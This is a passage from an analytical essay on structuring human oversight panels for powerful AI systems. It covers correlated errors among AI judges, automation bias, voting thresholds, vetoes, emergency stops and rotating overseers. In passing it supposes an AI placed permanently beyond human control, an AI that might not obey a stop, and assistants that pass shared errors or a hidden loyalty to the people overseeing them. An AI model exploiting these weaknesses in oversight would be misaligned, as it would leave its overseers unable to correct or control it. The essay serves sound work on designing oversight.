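| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 25 | under 0.0001% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

A small panel does worse if some questions are hard for everyone, but adding members eventually fixes this because most of them still get each question right. It can't help when a shared influence determines every member's answer. A company therefore needs to know why its overseers make the same mistakes, as well as how often.

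### AI judges that fail together

The best measurements of shared error come from panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven makers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise that figure above about 2.6.

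The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Standard ways of combining votes, such as giving better models more weight, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

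Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by giving five small open models two styles of instruction each. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a prompt. Over 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between judges was 0.21, and their ten votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes.

More capable models shared more of their mistakes. On a set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was still right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven judges of mixed ability, whose votes were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. On a second set, which tested judgements about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and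 colleagues therefore warn that the effective number of independent votes does not predict the majority's accuracy.

They also found that the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable, if errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges with the same weakness. An oversight panel could have this problem if three of its five members used the same assistant.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to people. Kohli estimated that ten human votes would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of test, so people seem to share fewer mistakes than AI models. But the estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and it is probably too high because the correct answer was whatever most of them said. The people also worked without AI. The studies of AI judges measured errors on short questions, not changes in values, and don't estimate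 how often several overseers' values would change in the same way. They are more relevant to the overseers' AI assistants. If five overseers each rely on a different leading model, the models' advice may be worth fewer than two independent opinions.

### Do people inherit the errors of a shared adviser?

Overseers might still catch mistakes that their assistants all make. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that AI models had passed their errors on to forecasters on Metaculus, a website where users estimate the chances of future events.

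Spiro first gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent votes. But some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two perfect forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors, because both forecasts miss the result by the same amount.

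The next test used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts from before that month with its forecasts from after January 2023. The crowd had moved somewhat towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the crowd.

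The result is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. An effect of the size Spiro estimated would have reached statistical significance only 23% of the time, and a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Nobody recorded which forecasters had used AI. The crowd's forecast was a type of median, which barely moves if a minority copies a model, and its members were experienced forecasters who were more accurate than the AI. An overseer who needs an assistant because the material is too difficult is in a weaker position than these forecasters to resist its errors.

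Spiro also compared errors across five subject areas and found that, before ChatGPT's release, people already tended to err in the same areas as the models (correlation 0.87). Five areas are too few to be sure, but this suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If they did, an overseer who asks an assistant for a second opinion may get their own mistake back, stated more confidently.

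#### Advice compared with separate judgements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of advice more directly, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People made some of these judgements after seeing an AI's advice and others alone. The researchers used the unaided judgements to calculate how a different procedure would have performed. A person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

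Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the correct AI 71% of the time. The tiebreaker was needed in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The comparison reverses when the AI is wrong, which is when an overseer matters most. In those cases, people with advice did about 5 points worse than people without it, so they adopted some of the AI's errors. But the procedure with separate judgements did about 12 points worse than people with advice. It counts the AI's answer as a vote, and people often make the same mistake as the AI even when they haven't seen its answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

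The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. On these figures, advice becomes the better choice if mistakes made when the AI is wrong are more than roughly three times as harmful as mistakes made when it is right. An oversight panel judging irreversible actions could easily be in that position. The panel could still collect human judgements before showing anyone the AI's answer, without giving the AI a vote.

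Separate judgements also require people who can judge the question without help. In a test on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, the procedure did worse than advice with explanations. Unaided overseers may do no better on a plan of several thousand pages.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the same procedure with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the procedure was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. Their mathematical model shows that this advantage depends on people and AI making different mistakes. If people's errors closely match both one another's and the AI's, the procedure can't beat both the human majority and the AI alone.

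Consulting more AI advisers does not reliably help either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from one, three or five AIs. People with three advisers estimated incomes with 73.7% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for those with one, and were also more accurate on a question about dating. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on either task. Some people with three advisers said they changed their answer if all three disagreed with them, which would be reasonable only if the advisers' errors were largely independent.

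### Earlier evidence from programmers and flight crews

Engineers discovered decades ago that people working separately can make the same mistakes. Some safety systems run several programs written by different people and accept the majority answer, on the assumption that the programs will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

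Across a million tests, six of the programs never failed and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently. In two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The causes were ordinary misunderstandings. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. The common faults found in a first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so shared training at one university did not explain the pattern. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the less experienced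 students.

The experiment covered a single small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that the benefit of voting may be much smaller than it would be if programs failed independently, not that voting is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the experiment with AI programmers, reports that voting among several programs was on average more reliable than using one.

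In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used flight simulations to test whether two people relying on the same faulty aid resist its errors better than one person does. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes how 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. A computer told them when to respond to gauges and map positions, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

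On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. In a related experiment, people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 unannounced events, while those who had never had it missed 0.18 of the same events. People could do the job without the aid, but having it made them less watchful.

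Telling people that they had to verify the computer's instructions made no significant difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining to them how people come to trust automation too much reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice events the computer had missed.

The experiment shows that seating a second person beside the first may add nothing, which is a real risk for a panel that discusses one assistant's summary together. It doesn't show that two separate votes would fail together as often, because each pair shared a display, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do.

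### What could restore independence?

The simplest way to reduce shared mistakes is to choose overseers who differ from one another. Copies of one emulation that read the same material are worth little more than one vote. If human overseers' errors had a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, the range Spiro cites for forecasters, five votes would be worth between 2.3 and 3.6 independent ones. Different backgrounds should help, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that they help less than expected, because some problems mislead most people in the same way.

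Using assistants from different makers adds little protection against shared mistakes. In Kohli's test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different makers, and using only the best model from each maker lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different makers and 0.40 between models from Google alone. Using several makers is still worthwhile as protection against a hidden loyalty or fault that one maker has put into its model.

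Mixing strong and weak models worked better, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. A company could give one overseer an older or simpler assistant, or none at all. But a weaker assistant will make more mistakes of its own, and an overseer who depends on it may not follow what the others are discussing. Christiano's warning about unequal abilities applies here too, so this overseer might be more useful raising objections than serving as a full voting member.

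Giving overseers separate sources of information protects against another shared weakness, which is dependence on a single source. Braha and de Aguiar's review describes a result in which a single influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however many members the group has. If all five overseers see only the AI system's own summary of its plan, the panel can't be much more reliable than the summary. They should all still receive the same signed plan, but they can investigate it separately. One might read the code, another might run tests, and a third might question the engineers. Each would then know less about what the others examined, so they would still need to meet before the final vote.

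Overseers should record their votes before they meet. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, voters repeatedly copy or oppose one another's views, which can make the majority less accurate than if they had listened only to a few committed leaders. Accuracy falls most in networks where a few people have many connections, because those people's views spread to everyone else. The model leaves out the main benefit of discussion, since its voters never exchange evidence. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) describes the trade-off for people using AI advice. Making a private judgement first can preserve information that would otherwise be lost, but getting advice early can supply knowledge the person lacks.

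A panel could get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by voting twice. Each overseer writes down a vote and the reasons for it before seeing the others' votes or any shared AI recommendation. They then discuss the plan and vote again. If three members change their minds after hearing the same argument, someone can find that argument in the record and examine it before the action goes ahead.

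The first votes would also help reveal shared errors. Five independent overseers who are each right 90% of the time would be unanimous on only 59% of questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, suggest that unusually rare disagreement may be a sign that advisers are not independent, after allowing for easy questions and differences in ability. They note that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, and that people often treat related opinions as independent.

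Test questions with known answers would measure r more directly, but a company would need many of them. A shared failure that happens 2% of the time would appear only about twice in a hundred questions, and in about one in eight sets of that size it would not appear at all. The questions would also have to resemble the unfamiliar situations in which Dai expects human judgement to fail, and perhaps nobody knows the right answers to questions like that.

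## How many overseers should have to agree, and who should hold a veto?

The company in the running example could require more than a simple majority before its AI system moves to a new data centre. A threshold rule lets an action go ahead only if at least k of the n overseers approve it. With five overseers, a threshold of three is a simple majority, and a threshold of five gives every overseer a veto.

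Requiring more votes to approve a plan makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful blocks more common. Suppose again that each of the five members has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, and that drifted members always vote wrongly. A dangerous plan passes if enough members have drifted to reach the threshold, and a good plan fails if too few sound members remain to reach it. Two drifted members are enough to block a good plan when the threshold is four, and one is enough when it is five.

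| Approvals needed | Chance of approving a bad plan | Chance of blocking a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many plans are bad. If half of all plans are bad, a threshold of four beats a majority vote only when a wrongful approval does more than 9 times as much harm as a wrongful block. For unanimity to beat a threshold of four, a wrongful approval must do more than 729 times as much harm. If one plan in ten is bad, these ratios rise to 81 and 6,561, because the panel has more good plans to block by mistake. A ratio of several thousand is easy to defend for an action that might put a powerful AI permanently beyond human control, but not for a software update that engineers can reverse in an hour.

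Higher thresholds do little against common-cause failure. In the earlier example, a single influence makes all five members drift together in 2% of cases. Moving from a majority to unanimity then lowers wrongful approvals only from 2.5% to 2.0%, but raises wrongful blocks from 2.5% to 36%.

The direction of drift also matters. The table assumes that a drifted member gets every plan wrong, but a real one might become too permissive and approve everything. If all drift were like that, drifted members would never block a good plan, and requiring unanimity would guard against bad plans with little downside. If drift instead made overseers too fearful to approve anything, they would never approve a bad plan, and a high threshold would only make it harder for good plans to pass. Shi and colleagues found that AI assistance was associated with more wrongful approvals, which is a weak reason to worry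 more about permissiveness.

Ordinary mistakes make unanimity look worse. If sound members also vote wrongly 5% of the time, a panel of five that requires unanimity blocks 54% of good plans.

### What happens if the overseers don't agree?

Every threshold rule needs a default for when too few overseers approve, and usually the default is that nothing changes. If everyone must approve an action, any one overseer can choose inaction, so a veto is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

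Suppose attackers are breaking into hospital computers, and an AI system proposes a repair that would shut them out. If all five overseers must approve the repair, a single veto leaves the hospitals exposed. For decisions like this, a unanimity rule makes the outcome depend on one person's judgement, which is the problem the panel was meant to solve. It is worse than having a single overseer, because the person who decides is whichever of the five is most inclined to refuse.

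In most American states, neither conviction nor acquittal is the default when a criminal jury disagrees. *Nonunanimous Aquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) explains that 49 states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict in serious cases. If the jurors can't agree, the result is a mistrial. Oregon lets ten of twelve jurors acquit.

An oversight panel could use a similar rule. Four approvals would let a plan go ahead, four refusals would end it, and anything in between would send it back for changes and then to a different panel. With the same 10% chance of drift, the first panel would approve 0.046% of bad plans, refuse 0.046% of good ones, and leave 8.1% of all plans undecided. The rule works only if the decision can wait and the second panel doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

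#### Irreversible acts

Some actions can't be undone. Once a company publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't get every copy back. If the overseers wrongly block the release, they can still approve it next month. This difference justifies requiring four or five overseers to approve such actions, provided that waiting keeps the choice open.

Waiting for overseers to agree can also cause irreversible harm. In Wei Dai's example of the computer game with seemingly sentient creatures, the panel can't undo deleting them or any suffering they experience while it waits. A high threshold for deletion makes sense here only if the panel can also pause the game without destroying it.

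#### Routine acts

An AI system that runs much of a company's research may ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Blocking 8% of its good requests would hold up a lot of useful work and might encourage engineers to find ways around the panel. For small, reversible actions, a majority vote is probably strict enough. The company could even let one overseer decide and allow any other overseer to refer the question to the full panel.

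That overseer should be assigned before the request arrives. If any of the five may approve a request, an applicant can keep asking until one says yes, and a bad request could get through 41% of the time. With an assigned overseer, the figure is 10%.

#### Emergency stops

Giving one person power is easiest to justify when they can use it only to stop something. Three overseers may be impossible to reach in the middle of the night, and a fast AI system could do a lot of damage before they meet. If any one of five overseers can halt the system, the halt is unavailable only if all five have drifted. If they drift independently, the chance of that is 0.001%. The drawback is a 41% chance that at least one of them has drifted and could halt the system for a bad reason.

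Time limits can reduce that downside. One overseer could stop the system for a day, after which the stop would expire unless a majority extended it. To prevent a drifted member from halting the system repeatedly, the rules could suspend a member's power to stop it after colleagues had overturned several of that member's stops. The company might also require three approvals to restart the system early, so that one permissive member can't cancel a justified halt.

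Stopping must also be safe. Cutting off a system that is balancing an electricity grid is riskier than pausing a research program, so an emergency stop for the grid should hand control to a simpler system that engineers have already tested. Whether a powerful AI would obey the stop is a separate, technical question.

### The cost of getting everyone to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied how strict a voting rule should be in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a group's voting rule without knowing which future votes that person would win. The person expects two kinds of cost.

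Buchanan and Tullock called the harm from other people's decisions "external costs". These fall as the number of people who must agree rises. Under unanimity they reach zero, because each member can refuse anything harmful to them. "Decision-making costs" are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, and these rise with the number who must agree. If k is that number, C(k) the expected external costs and D(k) the expected decision-making costs, the best rule is the one that minimises

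C(k) + D(k)

The difficulty of reaching agreement rises most steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs three votes out of five, the others can seek another vote when one member demands too much in return for theirs. They can't do this if it needs all five, so the most stubborn member gains the most. An overseer could, for example, hold up an urgent security repair until colleagues approved an unrelated project. Requiring only four votes removes much of this power, because the group can proceed when one member refuses.

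Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could severely damage them, such as changes to their property rights. Their example was a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it allows a new use for a piece of land. For most of what governments do, the possible harm to each person is smaller, and a rule that requires less agreement would be better. This supports setting a panel's threshold by the type of action.

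The comparison fails because overseers mostly guard other people's interests. Unanimity removes external costs for people who have a vote, since each of them guards their own interests. But a bad approval could harm millions of people who have no vote, even if all five overseers are satisfied with it.

Another difference is that an oversight panel can't settle disagreements through payments between members without letting them sell approvals, which is a form of collusion. In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock show how compensation can make unanimity workable. If a factory's smoke does more damage than it would cost to prevent, the neighbours can agree to pay for cleaner equipment, and everyone benefits. Without these payments, a panel would probably deadlock more often than their theory suggests. They argue that even with compensation, unanimity is clearly the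 best rule only if reaching agreement takes no time or effort.

Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested the trade-off with 17 groups of five people. Each member had a favourite point on a grid, and the group had to choose one point. Members lost more money the further the group's choice was from their favourite. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected. Before each of nine rounds, members saw these costs and voted on whether a decision should need one, two, three, four or five approvals.

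They responded much as Buchanan and Tullock had predicted. People wanted an average of 2.2 approvals when distance cost little and votes cost a lot, and 3.7 when those costs were reversed. No group chose unanimity in any of the 153 rounds. Groups that required fewer approvals earned more on average. Seven rounds ended without a decision, all under rules that required three or four approvals.

This is good evidence that people adjust voting rules to costs, but it does little to support lenient rules on an oversight panel. The worst possible result was a round that paid nothing. Every proposed point was also efficient, meaning that no alternative would have made one member better off without hurting another. Even a completely selfish proposer could not have caused a disaster, so the groups risked little under a lenient rule.

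### Poland's liberum veto

The best-known case of paralysis by veto is the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a state ruled by an elected king and a parliament of nobles. The parliament had long tried to decide by general agreement, and deputies usually bargained with objectors until the objectors gave way. In 1652, the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to extending a session past its time limit and left. The presiding officer accepted that one objection was enough to end the session. This set the precedent for the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto"), which let any deputy end a session and cancel everything it had passed.

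Deputies later used the veto before a session's time was up, and eventually before the session had begun its business. About a third of the roughly 150 parliaments held between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, often because of a veto. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the last of the country by 1795.

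Historians disagree about how much of this the veto caused. An older view is that it was a main cause of the country's collapse. Others see it as a symptom of deeper weaknesses, such as devastating wars in the seventeenth century, a poorly funded army and noble families stronger than the king. A deputy who broke up a session was often acting for one of these families or for a foreign court, which might have found other ways to obstruct the parliament. Historians also dispute how badly the country was governed during this period, since local assemblies took over some of the parliament's work. The veto also had sincere defenders, who valued it as protection against a king who wanted absolute power.

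If the veto was mainly a symptom, an oversight panel whose members behave better might avoid the same outcome. But a rule that is safe only when everyone behaves well protects poorly against drift. Bargaining also worked for a long time, which suggests that a panel's first few years may reveal little about how members will eventually use their vetoes.

The liberum veto was especially destructive because one objection cancelled a whole session's work and the ordinary parliament could not override it. The nobles' main way around the veto was to form a confederation, a special association whose parliaments could decide by majority. The parliament that abolished the veto met under this arrangement. An oversight panel could avoid both problems by limiting each veto to a single action and providing for an override from the start. For instance, four members could override a veto after a fixed delay,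 although the veto would then become a power to postpone.

### Can unanimity lead to more wrongful approvals?

The threshold table assumes that sound overseers vote for what they privately believe. If they do, unanimity is the best protection against wrongful approvals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that it may not be when voters depart from their private beliefs. They wrote about juries, but the argument applies equally to a panel that must approve plans unanimously.

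Suppose none of the five overseers has drifted. Half of all plans are dangerous, and each overseer forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time. They vote without talking to one another. For now, they consider approving a dangerous plan and rejecting a safe one equally bad.

Ana, one of five overseers, has the impression that a plan is dangerous. If anyone else vetoes the plan, it fails whatever she does, so her vote matters only if the other four approve. In that case, if they vote on their own impressions, all four must think the plan is safe. Four favourable impressions against her unfavourable one make it about 98% likely that the plan is safe, so she should approve it.

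But the other overseers can reason in the same way. If everyone always approved, Ana would learn nothing about the plan from their approvals and would have no reason to ignore her doubts. In the stable result, overseers with a favourable impression always approve, and those with an unfavourable one approve just often enough that a doubter would do equally well by approving or vetoing. In this example, doubters approve 56% of the time.

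This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For five overseers, it gives the following error rates.

| Rule and behaviour | Wrongful approval | Wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, voting on private impressions | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity, voting on private impressions | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, voting strategically | 11% | 37% |

With strategic voting, unanimity is worse than a majority vote on both counts. Adding overseers makes wrongful approvals more common, from 7.9% with three overseers to 11% with five, approaching 16% as the panel grows. With each extra member, a doubter is less likely to be the only one who has noticed a problem, so doubters defer more.

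The effect is weaker if overseers are more afraid of approving a dangerous plan. If they want to be at least 90% sure that a plan is safe, doubters approve only 18% of the time, and wrongful approvals fall to 0.46%. This is still about 14 times the rate when everyone votes on private impressions. Requiring four approvals would let through slightly more dangerous plans (0.67%) but block 26% of good ones instead of 59%. This case is probably closer to real oversight, since overseers would use strict rules mainly for actions they fear. The main drawback of unanimity here is still that it blocks good plans.

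The result also holds when each person's evidence can have any strength, rather than being simply "safe" or "dangerous". Duggan and Martinelli (1998) show in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* that as a jury grows, its chance of error falls to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity, where some chance of error always remains.

Strategic voting is not harmful in itself. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) studies large groups that decide by a threshold and in which neither side's committed supporters can settle the vote alone. It finds that strategic voters, even when they coordinate, almost always reach the decision the group would have made if everyone had known the facts. People who vote on their own impressions sometimes don't, because those impressions may favor one option regardless of the facts. For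 example, if most people get alarming news about a virus even when the risk is low, a group whose impressions are evenly split is probably facing a low risk, and strategic voters take this into account.

#### Discussion and deadlock

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that Feddersen and Pesendorfer left out two important features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree doesn't automatically acquit.

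Allowing mistrials changes when a juror's vote matters. Under Feddersen and Pesendorfer's rule, a vote counts only if all the other jurors vote to convict. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a vote also counts when all the others vote to acquit, because a single vote to convict would then cause a mistrial. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore no longer reason as if everyone else must have seen signs of it. An oversight panel would gain the same advantage by sending undecided plans to a second panel, if it required unanimity for both approval and refusal.

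Discussion helps more directly. Suppose the five overseers first hold a trial vote that doesn't count, so they all learn how many impressions were favourable. If they want the same thing, they will then agree on what to do. In the example where they want to be 90% sure, they approve if at least four impressions are favourable. The final vote is then unanimous, with the same error rates as a threshold of four. Coughlan's 1997 working paper gives general conditions under which jurors vote honestly if they can hold such discussions or if a mistrial is possible. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

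The votes that overseers record before they meet could serve as this trial vote. But Duggan and Martinelli point out that a single trial vote reveals all the evidence only if each person's evidence is a simple yes or no. An overseer who is slightly uneasy and one who has found a serious flaw might both vote "block", so overseers should also record how confident they are.

Members must also want the same thing, and drift puts that in doubt. A drifted overseer might lie in the trial vote to influence the others. Even an honest member who strongly favours a plan may keep a small doubt quiet if any colleague could use it to justify a veto. Feddersen later told Chen (*Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002) that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

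#### The laboratory test

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested these ideas on groups of three and six people. Each group had to work out which of two situations it was in, corresponding to guilt and innocence, and each member had a private clue. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity. Only some could share information before voting.

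Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even though their own clue suggested innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The groups' decisions fit the prediction less well, since wrongful convictions were less common under unanimity than under majority rule. People seem to defer to what they imagine their colleagues know, but not consistently enough to cancel unanimity's main advantage.

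The experiment gives reason to worry that overseers on a panel will defer to one another, but it doesn't show that unanimity is dangerous. Its tasks were simple, and its participants had no reason to fear a catastrophe. An overseer reviewing a plan of several thousand pages could easily defer more than they did, assuming that four able colleagues with large staffs would have noticed any serious flaw. A company could check for this by comparing each overseer's private first vote with the final one. If overseers often record doubts and then approve the plan, their vetoes are giving less protection than intended.

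### Peer k-oversight

A panel can also share authority by giving different overseers control of different steps, so that several of them can prevent the same harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formalizes this by defining an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm whatever the others did. A decision process has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome it can reach has at least k responsible agents.

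In their example, six factories take turns discharging one load of pollution each into one of three lakes. Each factory can choose between two of the lakes. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four choose it. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can always spread the pollution safely. It alone is responsible if the fish die, so this is one-oversight.

Now three agents share the work. Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber 2 and 5, and Green 3 and 6. If each lake has one load after the first three discharges, the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake and so no lake can get a fourth load. Otherwise, one lake has two loads, another has one and the third has none. Only the lake with two loads is in danger, and the two remaining factories that can reach it belong to different agents. Either agent can save the fish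 by choosing another lake. If the fish die, both agents are responsible, so the arrangement has two-oversight.

Two agents can do the same job. Pink controls the first three factories and Purple the last three. Each can put one load in each lake, which keeps the fish alive whatever the other does. More generally, Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control gives k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

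The smaller arrangement can even be safer. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of drifting, Pink and Purple can kill the fish only if both have drifted, which happens 1% of the time. With Red, Amber and Green, any two drifted agents can together kill the fish in one of the lakes, because each pair controls all four factories around one. At least two of the three drift 2.8% of the time. Adding an overseer without increasing the number who can prevent each harm may just create more combinations of overseers who can cause it.

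Under this definition, if five overseers each hold a veto and unanimously approve a disastrous plan, all five are responsible, because any one of them could have stopped it. If they approve it unanimously under majority rule, none is responsible, because no one could have stopped it alone. Mohsen and Naumov give a similar example in which three people all vote by secret ballot to kill a cat. Most of us would blame all three, but none of them is responsible under the definition, because changing one vote would not have saved the cat.

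The protection is weaker when inaction is harmful too. In the hospital example, each overseer can veto a bad repair but can't ensure that a good one goes ahead. If blocking a good repair counts as harm too, a unanimity rule may leave no one able to guarantee safety. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could require a higher k for more serious harms, which fits the case for reserving vetoes for irreversible acts.

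k-oversight also counts only who is able to prevent harm. It doesn't tell anyone whether those people will notice the danger or choose to act. Mohsen and Naumov say that two-oversight defends against one rogue agent, and that (k + 1)-oversight defends against k rogue agents who collude. This is true if the remaining agents use their power well. Five overseers who all trust the same flawed assistant could have five-oversight on paper and still approve the plan together.

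## Does rotating or resetting overseers stop drift?

Voting rules protect a panel only while enough of its members are sound, and members have more chances to drift the longer they serve. A company could respond by rotating its overseers or, if they are emulations, by resetting them. Both methods leave less time for drift to build up, but they also discard much of what the overseers have learned.

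### How a fixed panel decays

Computer engineers met this problem early. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied machines that run three copies of a circuit and take the majority output. If R is the chance that any one copy still works, the majority is right with probability

3R² − 2R³

Suppose each copy fails at a constant rate L, independently of the others, and never recovers. After time t, R is exp(−Lt), and the chance that the trio still gives the right output is

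3 exp(−2Lt) − 2 exp(−3Lt)

For overseers, L is the rate of drift. At 5% a year, a panel of three is more reliable than a single overseer for about 14 years and less reliable after that. The change comes at t = ln 2 / L, when each overseer has an even chance of having drifted. After this point, Condorcet's theorem implies that larger panels are less reliable. After 20 years, a single overseer has drifted with a probability of 63%, while the probability of having lost a sound majority is 69% for a panel of three and 74% for a panel of five.

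Malaiya (2020) points out in the lecture slides *Reliability Analysis Pt 2* that a trio lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single unit, which is about 17 years instead of 20 if drift is 5% a year. But the trio stays above 95% reliability almost three times as long, for about 2.9 years instead of one. A panel of three is therefore better suited to keeping oversight very safe for a few years than fairly safe for decades.

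Spacecraft designers could accept this because their missions were short. NASA's *Redundancy* reports that the tripled logic in the Saturn V rocket's onboard computer was about twenty times more reliable than a single version over a 250-hour mission. It also warns that voting can hide a failure. After one copy fails, the output is still right, but the system will fail if either remaining copy does, so it is less reliable than a single copy. The Saturn computer therefore had detectors that alerted ground equipment whenever the three copies disagreed.

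According to NASA, when one of three copies fails, the system can switch off one of the good copies too and rely on the last, because two copies that must both work fail twice as often as one. Replacing the failed copy with a spare works better. On an oversight panel, this would mean replacing the member who has drifted, but the company would first have to identify them.

### What does regular replacement gain?

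Rotation doesn't require anyone to identify the drifted member. Suppose the company replaces all three overseers every two years with people who are sound when they start. The chance that at least two of them drift within one term is 2.5%. Over ten terms, the chance of this happening at least once is about 23%, compared with 69% for a panel that never changes.

Rotation doesn't help with a lone overseer by this measure. Each of ten successive overseers has a 9.5% chance of drifting during their term, and the chance that at least one of them drifts is still 63%. If the rate of drift is constant, a newcomer is as likely to drift next year as someone who has served for ten years. Rotation helps the panel because two members now have to drift within the same two years.

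Replacement does limit how long a drifted overseer stays in office, even when there is only one.

| Arrangement over 20 years | Chance of failing at some point | Average time in a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer throughout | 63% | 7.4 years |
| A new overseer every two years | 63% | 1.0 years |
| The same panel of three throughout | 69% | 6.7 years |
| A new panel of three every two years | 23% | 2 months |

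The middle column matters most if a single bad approval could put an AI system permanently beyond control. The last column is more useful if the harm comes from many small approvals, and in that case it is well worth replacing the overseer even when there is only one.

These figures assume that overseers drift independently. If an AI assistant has a wrong argument that persuades most people, the argument may also persuade the overseers who are rotated in, in which case rotation would not stop the drift.

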